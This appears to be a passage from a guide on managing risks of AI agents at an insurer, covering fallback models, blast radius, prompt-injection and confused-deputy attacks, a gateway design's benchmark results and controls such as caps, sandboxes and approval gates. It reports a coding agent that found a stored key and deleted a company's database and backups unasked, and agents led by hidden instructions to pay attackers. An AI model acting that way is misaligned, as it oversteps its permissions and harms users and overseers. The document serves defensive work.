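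The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telephone networks bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, which is three times Anthropic's minimum notice for retiring a model.

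The report has a political purpose, and its claims about China's strategy matter less to an insurer than two practical points. First, a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Any model carries this risk, but it is harder to manage when the developer publishes little about safety. Second, a government can restrict the use of a model even if nobody can switch it off. The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If this were adopted, a company using one for such work would have to stop, even though the files were still on its own machines.

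### What a fallback plan needs

A fallback plan names what will do the work if the chosen model stops. For some deployments the answer can be a person. The insurer's plan for losing Model A might look like this:

| Deployment | What happens if Model A stops | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Employees use another approved model or write the letters themselves | A contract that covers the customer details they paste in |
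| Coding agent | Programmers work without it until a replacement passes its tests | A way to stop half-finished jobs and undo their changes |
| Claims agent | Model B writes the letters, and an employee makes the payments | Tests of Model B on letters, a way to switch off the payment tool, and enough trained employees |

The insurer has to test Model B in the claims agent, with the same instructions, tools and kinds of email, because a model that writes good letters elsewhere may not follow this agent's instructions correctly. Model B also needs its own approval tier, which would be High even without the payment tool because the model would still write to customers. If that approval depended on an outside evaluation, the insurer would struggle to arrange one on a Friday night.

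The insurer should give the data terms the same attention. Suppose it approved the claims agent on condition that no supplier keeps customers' emails. If Model B were a Covered Model on the standard terms, the first message sent to it would break that condition. Before it needs Model B, the insurer should sign the contract, settle where the supplier will process the data and choose the retention setting. It could then test the plan by switching to Model B for an hour on a quiet morning.

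The best substitute depends on what has gone wrong. In June an older Claude model would have been enough, without a new contract, but it would not help if Anthropic's whole service failed. A model from OpenAI or Google would cover that case, but a broad American export order could stop all three companies from serving a European insurer. An open-weight model on the insurer's own servers would still be available under such an order, though the insurer would have to pay for the servers and provide its own filters.

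### Is it worth testing a second supplier?

Each additional supplier means another contract, another set of credentials to protect and another round of tests for every deployment that might use it. The insurer, for instance, has to decide whether to test Model B for payments as well as letters. Suppose an employee needs three minutes to check each of the 400 test cases, so that one round takes 20 hours. If changes to the model or the agent require two rounds a year, keeping Model B ready to make payments would take 40 hours a year.

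Suppose also that the agent settles 100 claims each working day, and that an employee would need ten minutes for each. The June withdrawal lasted 12 working days, so a similar one would leave the insurer with 200 hours of manual work. At these invented figures, the tests would save more time than they take if such a withdrawal happened more than once every five years. There is too little history to say whether it will. The work would also arrive without warning, at nearly 17 hours a day, so the insurer would have to find two extra people on the first Monday or make customers wait. Avoiding that seems a good enough reason to test Model B for payments.

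A third supplier is much harder to justify. It would add another 40 hours a year and help only if Models A and B were both unavailable. That is unlikely unless one event stops both, such as a failure of the cloud provider that hosts them or an order against all American models. A third model exposed to the same event would not help, so the insurer should first make sure that Model B runs on a different cloud from Model A.

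## How much damage could an agent do before it is stopped?

The insurer needs to know the claims agent's blast radius, which is how much damage the agent could do before it needs a new authorisation or someone stops it. For instance, a hidden instruction in an invoice could lead the agent to pay an attacker. A fallback plan for when the agent stops working wouldn't help, because the agent would still be working but doing the wrong thing.

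### A term from data centres

"Blast radius" originally meant the area that an explosion damages, and engineers who run large computer systems borrowed the term for failures that spread. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes one such failure at Amazon's cloud business. On 21 April 2011, a botched network change made 13% of the storage volumes in one zone of data centres unavailable. The affected machines kept sending requests to a shared control system to arrange new copies of their data, which slowed that system for customers across the whole region. Amazon's engineers later built a database designed to stop failures from spreading this way. It was part of an approach they call "blast radius reduction", which aims to reduce the number of customers each failure affects, as well as making failures rare and short.

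A common way to limit damage is to divide a service into separate copies, or cells, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* describes a service with ten cells, where the failure of one leaves 90% of requests unaffected. The manifesto *Principles of Chaos Engineering* tells engineers who test live systems by deliberately breaking parts of them to minimise the "blast radius" of their experiments, meaning how much each one can disrupt.

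An agent doesn't stay in a compartment so easily, because its damage spreads through permissions. Two databases in different buildings are safe from the same fire, but if one password opens both, an agent with that password can wipe both. Jarmak therefore defines an agent's blast radius by its effective capabilities, meaning everything it can do in practice. For the insurer's coding agent, these would be:

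- Credentials: the passwords and keys it holds, and any it can find on the programmer's computer.
- Files: everything it can read, change or delete there.
- Network routes: the other computers it can contact.
- Tools: the functions the insurer has connected to it.
- Services that act on its behalf: for example, a publishing system that puts live whatever code the agent submits.

The services are the easiest to miss. Jarmak points out that an agent without permission to delete a backup may still be able to edit the policy that grants this permission, fetch an administrator's stored key, or ask a helper program with wider access to delete it. None of these routes would appear in a list of the agent's tools.

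It is much easier for an insurer to list what an agent could do, for example by checking what its passwords open, than to predict what it will do. In *SoK*, a survey of research on the security of agents, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove that no method of prediction can work for every possible agent. They imagine an agent with instructions to run another program, and to delete the whole system if and only if that program finishes. A perfect predictor would have to know whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can establish this. The proof doesn't rule out checking one particular agent that can take only 20 steps, but in practice nobody can foresee how a language model will respond to every email a stranger might write.

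### A database deleted in nine seconds

In spring 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. (This was a different incident from the 2025 deletion described in *The Loss of Control Playbook*.) The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the database, according to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. When someone asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken.

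The database was hosted by a company called Railway, whose side of the story Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While working on an unrelated problem, it found a Railway key stored on the user's computer and used it to send a single delete command. Railway offers keys limited to one project, but this one gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's API, which takes commands from other software, accepted the key and ran the deletion at once. The command also affected the database's backups, which then appeared to be unavailable.

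Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway recovered the database and all its data within days of the deletion, although Jarmak treats the backups as permanently lost. Railway also keeps backups at another site in case of disasters such as fires, but Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Another customer lost a database through the same command on 13 April 2026 and asked for help on Railway's forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. At the time, Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made by hand on its website, but no time to undo one that an agent made through its API. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to API deletions, as Tom's Hardware reported.

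### Reach, reversibility, speed and time to detection

The damage depends on four things that the insurer should estimate separately. Reach is what the agent can affect, which in PocketOS's case was everything in the account. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the damage, and how quickly. Speed is how much the agent can do in a given time. Time to detection is how long it takes someone to notice, and the insurer should add the time it then takes to stop the agent.

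Quick detection matters a great deal when damage builds up through repetition, but it is little use against a single irreversible command, because the damage is already done. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents that get stuck in loops, repeating calls to tools that may change a database or create support tickets. This can happen when limits on retries or running time are missing or don't cover the repeated step. An outsider may be able to set off such a loop with an ordinary document or support ticket. For example, an agent that pays the same claim once a minute will have made about five payments if it is stopped after five minutes, but nearly 2,900 if it runs for a weekend.

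A tempting shortcut is to score each quantity from 1 to 5, with 5 as the worst, and add up the scores. Suppose the insurer did this for three agents:

| Agent | Reach | Irreversibility | Speed | Time to detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Claims agent on a model five times as fast | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Agent that can delete a database and its backups | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 13 |

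The faster model adds only one point to the total, although the agent could now pay out five times as much before anyone stopped it. This is because the total adds the scores for speed and time to detection, while the possible damage depends on speed multiplied by time. The agent that can delete a database gets the same total as the ordinary claims agent, partly because people would notice the deletion at once, which lowers its score even though the data would already be gone. Scores like these are good enough for deciding which agents to examine first, but the insurer needs estimates in euros, files and hours to decide what an agent may do.

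### The claims agent's worst two hours

The claims agent settles about 100 claims on a working day, but only because that is how many arrive. Suppose it could make 60 payments an hour of up to 500 euros each, and that the insurer would need two hours to notice a problem and withdraw the payment credential. The largest possible loss would be:

60 payments an hour × 500 euros × 2 hours = 60,000 euros

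Upgrading to a faster model can increase an agent's blast radius even if nobody changes its permissions. If the insurer switches to a model that can make 300 payments an hour, the largest loss rises to 300,000 euros, but the agent's inventory entry still lists payments of up to 500 euros.

A total cap of 5,000 euros a day, enforced by the payment system, would limit the loss to that amount with either model. Payments would stop after ten minutes with the slower model and after two with the faster one. The cap would also delay some claims. If the insurer handled 100 claims a day and the average payment was more than 50 euros, the cap would be used up and the remaining claims would have to wait for an employee.

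The two hours is the least certain number in the calculation. If the trouble started at six on a Friday evening and nobody noticed until eight on Monday morning, the agent would have 62 hours, and the uncapped loss could reach 1.86 million euros even with the slower model. The cap would limit the loss to 20,000 euros, because the 62 hours include parts of four calendar days. If the cap applied to any 24-hour period instead of resetting at midnight, the limit would be 15,000 euros.

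All these figures are upper limits. A real loss would probably be smaller, because some of the payments would be genuine and banks might recover others. An upper limit is still useful because the insurer can calculate it without knowing how likely an attack is, which nobody can estimate with confidence.

A cap on payments does nothing about the agent's other permissions. Even a read-only permission can do harm, since whatever an agent can read may leave through what it writes, as Jarmak notes. With some more invented rates, the insurer's worst two hours would look like this:

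| Permission | Fastest rate | Most in two hours | Can the insurer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay claims | 60 an hour, up to 500 euros each | 60,000 euros | Partly, if banks or recipients return the money |
| Open customer files | 3,600 an hour | 7,200 files | No, once a copy has left |
| Send email from the claims address | 600 an hour | 1,200 emails | No, it can only send corrections |

The files may well be the worst of the three. A home insurance file can contain an address, a list of valuables and the dates of a family's holiday. The emails could contain promises of cover that the insurer never meant to give. It is better to keep the rows separate and set a limit for each than to convert everything into euros, because the price of a leaked file would be a guess, and that guess would be hidden among firmer figures in the total.

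### Permissions that are safe singly and harmful together

The table treats each permission separately, but some of the worst damage comes from combinations. The standard example, also used in Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026), is an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and email outsiders. Each permission is reasonable, but an agent with both can send the documents to an attacker without breaking either rule. Approving each action separately may not help, because actions can be individually safe but collectively dangerous (*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, 2026).

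The permissions may also belong to different agents. Suppose the claims agent can, as a precaution, pay only into the bank account on the customer's file. Another department later launches an agent that keeps customers' contact and bank details up to date. An attacker who gets the second agent to change an account number can then have the first agent send payments to that account. Whoever approved the second agent might have missed this danger, because only someone who knew how the first agent worked could see it.

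Whether a step is safe can depend on what follows it. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists the files in a folder, which is harmless in itself but may be preparation for deleting them. A check that looks only at the next step cannot distinguish the two cases. They also note that the same permission can serve harmless or harmful purposes. An agent with access to a mailbox can use it to summarise meeting notes or to find links for resetting passwords.

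The number of possible tool pairs grows quickly, from 3 with three tools to 45 with ten and 435 with thirty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point, that added tools, memory, credentials and channels to other agents multiply the opportunities for attack rather than adding to them. Nobody at the insurer will review 435 pairs carefully. It is easier to start with the outcomes the insurer most wants to prevent, such as customer data leaving the company, and work out which permissions each would require.

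### Inherited permissions and delegation

Agents often acquire permissions that nobody chose for them. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance specialists and found that agents in large companies usually run with the access of the employee who made them. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, said that if an employee who is allowed to see patients' records shares their agent with a colleague who isn't, the colleague can get the records by asking the agent. Anyone who takes over the agent also gets access to everything its maker could reach.

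Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and ten interviews cannot show how common the problem is. But any organisation can easily check the mechanism. At the insurer, a claims manager who can open every injury file might build an agent to answer colleagues' questions about car repairs. Unless someone gives the agent its own, narrower credential, those colleagues may also be able to use it to get information from the injury files.

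Authority also spreads through delegation, when one agent passes part of a task to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* follows a request from a government official through an orchestrating agent and a department's agent to an agent that can issue refunds. An attachment contains a planted instruction to ask for a refund. The department's agent reads it and requests the refund. The refund agent never reads the attachment, but complies because the request comes from the department's agent. Both are what security researchers call confused deputies, programs with genuine authority that someone else has tricked into using it for them.

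The specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted a map of such connections, showing which agents and tools a given agent can reach in one, two or three steps. The insurer could draw one if each inventory entry listed the agents the deployment can call. The map would be less useful for connections to agents outside the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between agents that one organisation governs alone, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. If the claims agent starts negotiating with a repair garage's agent, the insurer can switch off only its own agent.

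A limit that works for a single agent can also fail when that agent delegates. Suppose the claims agent has a cap of 5,000 euros and splits a backlog among ten sub-agents. If each sub-agent gets its own 5,000-euro cap, the ten together can pay out 50,000 euros.

### Limiting a whole chain of agents

*Bounded Agents*, by an independent researcher, proposes a way to stop authority from growing as it passes down a chain. Every tool request goes through a gateway outside the model. The gateway checks which agent is acting, whether the action is within that agent's permissions and remaining budget, whether it would complete a forbidden combination of actions, and whether it fits the task and purpose declared at the start. High-impact actions also need approval. The gateway refuses any action it cannot record.

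An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not perform. When one agent hands work to another, the gateway compares the first agent's scope with the scope allowed for the second agent's role. The second agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both, and it may not perform any combination of actions that either scope forbids. The hand-over therefore cannot expand the second agent's permissions, though it may reduce them.

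Each resource also has a damage score between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling on the damage it may do. Muruaga defines the maximal blast radius of the agent at position *i* in the chain as:

BR(*i*) = R(*i*) ∩ { *r* : blast(*r*) ≤ ceiling(*i*) − used(*i*) }

R(*i*) is the set of resources in the agent's scope, blast(*r*) is the damage score of resource *r*, and used(*i*) is the part of the budget the chain has already used. The symbol ∩ means that a resource must be in both sets. The blast radius is every resource that the agent has permission to touch and whose score fits within the remaining budget.

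In Muruaga's illustrative scoring, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's private record 0.72, an email to an outsider 0.78, and the production database 0.88. Suppose all five are in scope and the first agent, with a ceiling of 1, has already changed one calendar entry. It has 0.86 left, so it can reach everything except the database. By default, each hand-over multiplies the ceiling by 0.7, so the second agent's ceiling is 0.7. The 0.14 already used counts against it, which leaves 0.56, enough to reach only the document and the calendar. A third agent would have 0.49 − 0.14 = 0.35 and could reach only the calendar.

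The formula lists resources but doesn't measure the amount of damage, so the second agent's blast radius would include every team document in its scope, even though its budget would allow it to change only one.

The main theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, states that BR(*i*) is always contained in BR(*i* − 1), so an agent can never reach anything that the agent before it could not. The proof shows that the set of permitted resources cannot grow, because each hand-over keeps only what both scopes allow. The remaining budget cannot grow either, because the ceiling never rises and each agent inherits what the chain has already spent. If an attacker takes over the third agent, for example, the damage stays within that agent's limits.

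The theorem assumes that scope narrows or stays the same at every hand-over, that spending accumulates along the chain, and that a resource has the same score for every agent. It also assumes that the attacker cannot take over the gateway or forge its records. Under the theorem alone, the blast radius may stay the same from one agent to the next, and the ceiling falls only because of the default factor of 0.7.

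A second theorem covers harmful combinations of actions. It assumes that each outcome the insurer wants to prevent requires at least one forbidden pair of action types, and that the gateway checks actions one at a time. Under these assumptions, no permitted sequence of actions can produce any of those outcomes. Some attacks avoid forbidden pairs by adding a step, such as copying a confidential document into an ordinary file before sending it. To stop these, the gateway can also forbid ordered sequences of three or more actions.

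### What the tests found

Muruaga tested the design on 3,154 instances, mostly from public benchmarks of attacks on agents, although two of the groups of instances overlap. Muruaga ran the InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench tests without a model, sending the attacker's tool call directly to the checks, so every attack succeeded when the checks were off.

Muruaga ran a live model on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and inserted the attacker's tool call after the model's first legitimate one. This simulates a model that an attacker already controls. The test is demanding and sensible because it assumes the model won't resist the attack.

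| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench: disruptive attacks (200) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench: stealthy attacks (200) | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the task area | 0% |
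| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The checks worked best against attacks that need a combination of actions, such as reading data and then sending it away, and worst against attacks that need only one permitted action. The direct-harm attacks that got through used a type of action the agent was permitted to take, and the design does not check the details of such actions.

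In the AgentDojo tests with a compromised model, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files, which was possible because nobody had forbidden the combination of reading and deleting. The stealthy attacks that succeeded in Agent Security Bench did so because two kinds of tool that export data were mislabelled "write", so the ban on reading and then sending didn't apply to them.

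Muruaga also tested 99 chains of two to eight hand-overs, and all behaved as the theory predicts. He then designed 23 attacks with full knowledge of the system. Of the 24 variants of these attacks that aimed at a forbidden outcome, 23 failed. The one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it in another.

The gateway also made the agent less useful. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the share in which the agent completed the user's task fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them. In banking, the area closest to the insurer's, it fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approvals and to 50.0% with refusals. The simulated approver took no time, so the figures don't include the time a real one would spend. The checks themselves take about a quarter of a millisecond at the slow end.

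These results are better evidence for limits outside the model than for this particular design. On the AgentDojo tasks where the two could be compared, Progent, an earlier permission system, also blocked every attack, and its agents completed slightly more of the users' tasks. All the benchmarks are artificial, and there are no results from a working company.

### What the theorem leaves to people

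The theorem guarantees only that the blast radius doesn't grow along the chain. The blast radius could still be large, and the damage scores could be wrong. If someone scored every resource at zero, the theorem would still hold, but the budget would never stop anything.

Muruaga's suggested scores are weighted averages: 40% for how many people or systems a resource affects, 40% for irreversibility and 20% for the sensitivity of the data. They have some of the weaknesses of scores from 1 to 5. A resource with 0.1 for the number affected, 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.1 for sensitivity scores 0.46, and so does one with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 in the same order. Damage to the first would be permanent, while damage to the second would be widespread but easy to repair, yet they count equally towards the budget. The insurer could avoid this by requiring approval for anything irreversible, whatever its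 score.

People also have to write the list of forbidden combinations. Three to nine pairs were enough in each area Muruaga tested, which is a manageable amount of work, but mistakes can have serious consequences. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the share of data theft attempts that succeeded rose from 0% to 39.9%. The second theorem offers no protection against outcomes that nobody anticipated.

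Sometimes the insurer cannot forbid a dangerous combination because the job requires it. The claims agent, for example, has to both read customers' files and send emails. The design allows the declared purpose to lift the ban on a combination, but the guarantee then no longer covers it. The insurer would need a more specific rule, such as allowing the agent to write only to the address on the file it has just opened.

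The first theorem also compares each agent only with the one before it. If the claims agent hands work to ten sub-agents at once, each can stay within its own limit while together they exceed the claims agent's limit, unless all ten draw on one shared budget.

The most serious gap for the insurer is that the gateway restarts its count with each session. The claims agent would probably handle each claim in its own session. An attacker who submitted 120 false invoices would then start 120 sessions, each with one permitted payment of 500 euros. Every session would pass all the checks, and the insurer would lose 60,000 euros. The daily cap therefore has to be in the payment system, which can count payments across all agents and sessions.

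## Which limits on agents' actions work, and what do they cost?

A daily cap in the payment system holds even if an attacker has complete control of the claims agent. The insurer could write the same cap into the agent's instructions at almost no cost, but then the protection would depend on the model following them.

### Why a rule in the prompt is weaker

Suppose the instructions forbid the agent to pay out more than 5,000 euros a day. A hidden instruction in an email may override that rule, and models also break rules when nobody is attacking them. A model that obeyed an instruction on 99.9% of claims and handled 100 claims a day would disobey about once every ten working days. The model also has no way to follow this particular rule, because each claim has its own session and the model cannot see what the agent has paid in the others.

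For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build products with agents. Eight worried about agents breaking the rules in their prompts, and one said such constraints "are not really constraints".

*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends a "security box" around the agent. This is ordinary software that follows fixed rules about which tools the agent can use, what it can do with them and which data it can reach. Amazon sells such software, so it has an interest in the argument, but others give similar advice. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* tells developers to let the system that carries out an action, rather than the model, decide whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends placing each control as close as possible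 to the effect it limits. For payments, that means in the payment system.

Written rules are still useful because they can cover things that permissions can't, such as not speculating about who caused an accident, and firmer wording makes agents harder to trick. But a written rule should never be the only barrier to an action whose consequences the insurer could not accept.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

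OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving an AI application more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. It ranked sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of the main security risks for applications built on language models and rose to third in the August 2026 edition, which drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion (OWASP, 2026). OWASP's announcement quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who advises organisations to limit, before an agent acts, what it can reach if it is fooled (OWASP, 2026).

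Narrow, short-lived credentials are a good first limit. A narrow credential works only for the system and action that a task needs, and a short-lived one expires after minutes or hours. OpenAI describes a setup in which giving an agent a task creates a token tied to that task, the agent and the person who asked. The agent's software exchanges the token for a key to one system. The key stays out of the text that the model reads, so nobody can trick the model into revealing it.

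For the claims agent, such a key might open one customer's file for ten minutes. An attacker who took over that session could read one file, instead of the 7,200 the agent might otherwise open in two hours. Narrow keys would also have protected PocketOS, whose agent found a stored key that gave access to the company's whole account.

An agent with a valid key can still do harm within the key's scope, and the key may be checked too early. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that receives its permissions at start-up and keeps using them after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The systems behind the agent should therefore check every request afresh. Short-lived keys also reduce reliability, because all the agents stop if the service that issues the keys fails.

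### Reading and writing

A database can let an account read records but not change them. It will then reject any delete command the model sends through that account. OWASP gives the example of a tool meant only to read data that connects through an account that can also change and delete it. Nobody would notice the mistake in ordinary use, because the tool still works.

Agents with write access also need limits on where they can write. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives an agent write access to the whole file system so the agent can install security updates. A malicious insider without IT privileges asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, which also prevents an agent from erasing the record of its own actions.

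An agent with read-only access can still leak data, as the claims agent's access to customer files shows. The access may also not stay read-only, because an update to a connector, the software that links an agent to another service, can add an action that changes data. OpenAI recommends blocking any new action until the connector's owner has reviewed it.

### Lists of allowed tools

An allow list names the tools that an agent may use, and a gateway blocks all others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend listing approved versions as well as names, because attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to genuine ones. Models are also more likely to choose a tool with a persuasive description, so an agent that can use any tool may choose a poor one.

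Restricting an agent to a list of permitted tools can be pointless if one of those tools is broad. If the coding agent can use a command line, it can do almost anything its user account allows, so removing a separate "delete file" tool doesn't stop it from deleting files.

An agent may also use a permitted tool for a purpose that nobody approved. OpenAI imagines an invoice-processing agent that finds the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and renews it to keep the invoices moving. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but it has committed the company to a contract. A gateway that checks the details of each request could prevent this by accepting only payments that match an approved invoice. The insurer would have to write and maintain such a rule for each tool, which is much more work than listing the permitted tools.

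### Caps on spending and speed

A payment system can enforce a daily total, and a gateway can limit the number of requests per minute or the length of a job. These caps work well against loops and repeated theft because they take effect even if nobody notices a problem. Three developers in the IBM interviews described such time limits, and one team stops its agent after too many rounds.

A cap does not prevent the first harmful action, such as a single command that deletes a database. An attacker can also use it to cause delays. Ten false claims of 500 euros each would use up the insurer's 5,000-euro cap, and genuine customers would then have to wait for an employee. A smaller cap for each customer would make this harder, although an attacker with several stolen identities could still do it.

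### Isolated environments and restricted networks

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, that separates the agent from the rest of the computer. OpenAI points out that the software that runs an agent does not provide isolation by itself, so organisations should not assume they have it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends nesting several limits, with a sandbox inside restrictions on files, then on the network, then on request rates and spending. Its example is OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool that can work without asking for permission because its sandbox limits the damage it can do. Isolation can therefore reduce how often an agent interrupts people for approval.

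A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If a programmer copies a key to the live customer database into the sandbox so that the agent can test something, the agent can reach that database. A model that is strong at hacking may also find a flaw in the sandbox.

Network restrictions let an agent contact only listed addresses. They can stop it from sending stolen data to an attacker's server, but not from sending data through a permitted service such as email. Overly crude restrictions can also block useful work. For example, a rule against all web requests would block dangerous connections, but it would also break those that many companies' systems use to exchange data over internal web addresses.

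In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real outside systems because their test environment was misconfigured. Organisations therefore need to check that their limits work in practice. The insurer could run a small program inside the coding agent's sandbox every night and after each settings change. The program would try to contact an address that the firewall should block and read a file that should be inaccessible, and would alert the security team if either attempt succeeded. OpenAI likewise advises organisations to test a control under realistic conditions and confirm the result at the system it protects.

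### Reversible actions and separate backups

Some systems can make an agent's actions reversible. A database can hide a deleted record for 48 hours before erasing it, and a document store can keep every earlier version of a file. The insurer could make payments reversible by holding each one for a day before sending it. Customers would wait a day longer, and the delay would help only if somebody reviewed the payments during that time.

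Backups protect against damage the system cannot undo itself, but only if the agent cannot reach them. At PocketOS, one command affected both the database and its backups. The insurer should keep its copies in a separate account, make sure no agent holds a credential for that account or can edit its deletion rules, and practise restoring the data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend ways to return an agent to a known good state but do not discuss separate backups, which seems a serious omission.

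Restoring a backup can't undo a sent email or a leaked file. One of the IBM developers designed an agent so that people could undo whatever it did, but acknowledged that some agent actions can't be reversed. Those actions are the best candidates for approval in advance.

### Approval gates and reflexive approval

An approval gate holds a request until a person accepts it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a sensible order of checks, in which software refuses forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends only the rest to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples of such actions include resetting a system and deleting critical records. OpenAI says reviewers should see what will change and where any data will go, not just the name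 of a familiar service.

An approval gate fails when the reviewer approves requests without reading them. AWS warns that people who must approve every action will start to do so reflexively, and will then be liable for mistakes they had little chance of catching. An agent's confident, polished explanations can also mislead reviewers into approving harmful actions, which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists among the main risks of agents.

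These warnings are plausible, but they don't include measurements of how often people approve requests without reading them. The rate probably depends heavily on the workload and the design of the screen, so the insurer would need to measure its own anyway. A supervisor could add 20 false claims to a month's queue, each with a clear fault such as an account number that doesn't match the customer's file, and make sure none of them can be paid. If the employee catches 12, the gate stops roughly 60% of obvious mistakes, though with so few tests the true figure could easily be 40% or 80%.

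Sending fewer requests to the reviewer should help. At three minutes each, checking all 100 of a day's claims would take five hours. If software approved the routine claims and held back only the 15 largest or strangest, the reviewer could spend six minutes on each and finish in an hour and a half. Nobody would check the other 85 before payment, so the insurer would still need the cap.

AWS recommends basing an agent's autonomy on its record. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the reviewer decided and what happened afterwards. If the agent and the reviewer agree for long enough on one type of action, the organisation stops requiring advance approval for it and checks a record of those actions later. Reflexive approval would make this evidence unreliable, because a reviewer who accepts everything agrees with the agent every time. The insurer should therefore give more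 weight to the later outcomes and the planted mistakes than to the rate of agreement.

A second model can do some of the reviewing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But 17 of the 35 developers in the IBM interviews worried that their controls were inconsistent, and many of those controls ran on language models themselves. One developer said that adding such a check meant adding another point of failure. OpenAI accepts these checks as advice, but not as the only protection against something that must never happen automatically.

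### Stopping an agent

OpenAI explains that to stop an agent safely, someone must both end its task and cancel its keys. Ending the task may not cancel keys that other services already hold, and cancelling the keys doesn't halt work that has already begun. The claims agent might, for instance, have queued 30 payments that the bank will still process under the earlier authorisation. After both steps, whoever stops the agent has to check the queue.

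Software can react faster than a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. But these rules can also restrict an agent whose unusual behaviour is harmless. After a hailstorm, for example, the claims agent might receive ten times its normal number of claims, and an automatic rule could shut it down when customers need it most.

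OpenAI recommends practising the response before giving agents broad autonomy. At the insurer, the claims systems manager could practise stopping the agent during a run of test claims, without help from the programmer who built it, while a colleague times the exercise. The earlier estimate of a 60,000-euro loss assumed it would take 120 minutes to notice a problem and withdraw the payment credential. If the withdrawal turned out to take 90 of those minutes, and practice cut it to ten, the largest loss without a cap would fall to 20,000 euros.

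### Amazon's four scopes of agency

Few agents need every limit at full strength. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four levels by how much they can do without a person, and calls for stronger controls at each higher level. It illustrates the levels with an agent that arranges meetings.

| Scope | What the meeting agent does | Controls that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Searches calendars when asked and suggests times, but cannot book | Read-only accounts, user sign-in, checks on inputs, a fixed sequence of steps |
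| 2. Prescribed agency | Prepares an invitation and waits for a person to approve it | A secure approval process that the agent cannot bypass |
| 3. Supervised agency | Books a meeting by itself after a person asks for one | Continuous monitoring, firm limits on permissions, an off switch |
| 4. Full agency | Notices in the minutes that people agreed to meet again, and sends the invitation unasked | Detection of unusual behaviour, automatic containment, regular human audits |

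The boundary between scopes 2 and 3 is the most useful part. AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* places a system in scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific change. If a supplier says that people "oversee" its agent, an organisation can therefore ask whether the agent can make any change without such approval, and can check the answer.

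Amazon also varies its protection of an agent's memory, the information it keeps from one task to the next. An attacker who plants an instruction there may influence the agent long after the original email has gone. In scopes 1 and 2, Amazon recommends letting agents read their memory but not rewrite it. It also recommends a separate memory for each user, with expiry dates. In regulated settings, it wants separate logs of the actions an agent took and of the information and reasoning that led to them.

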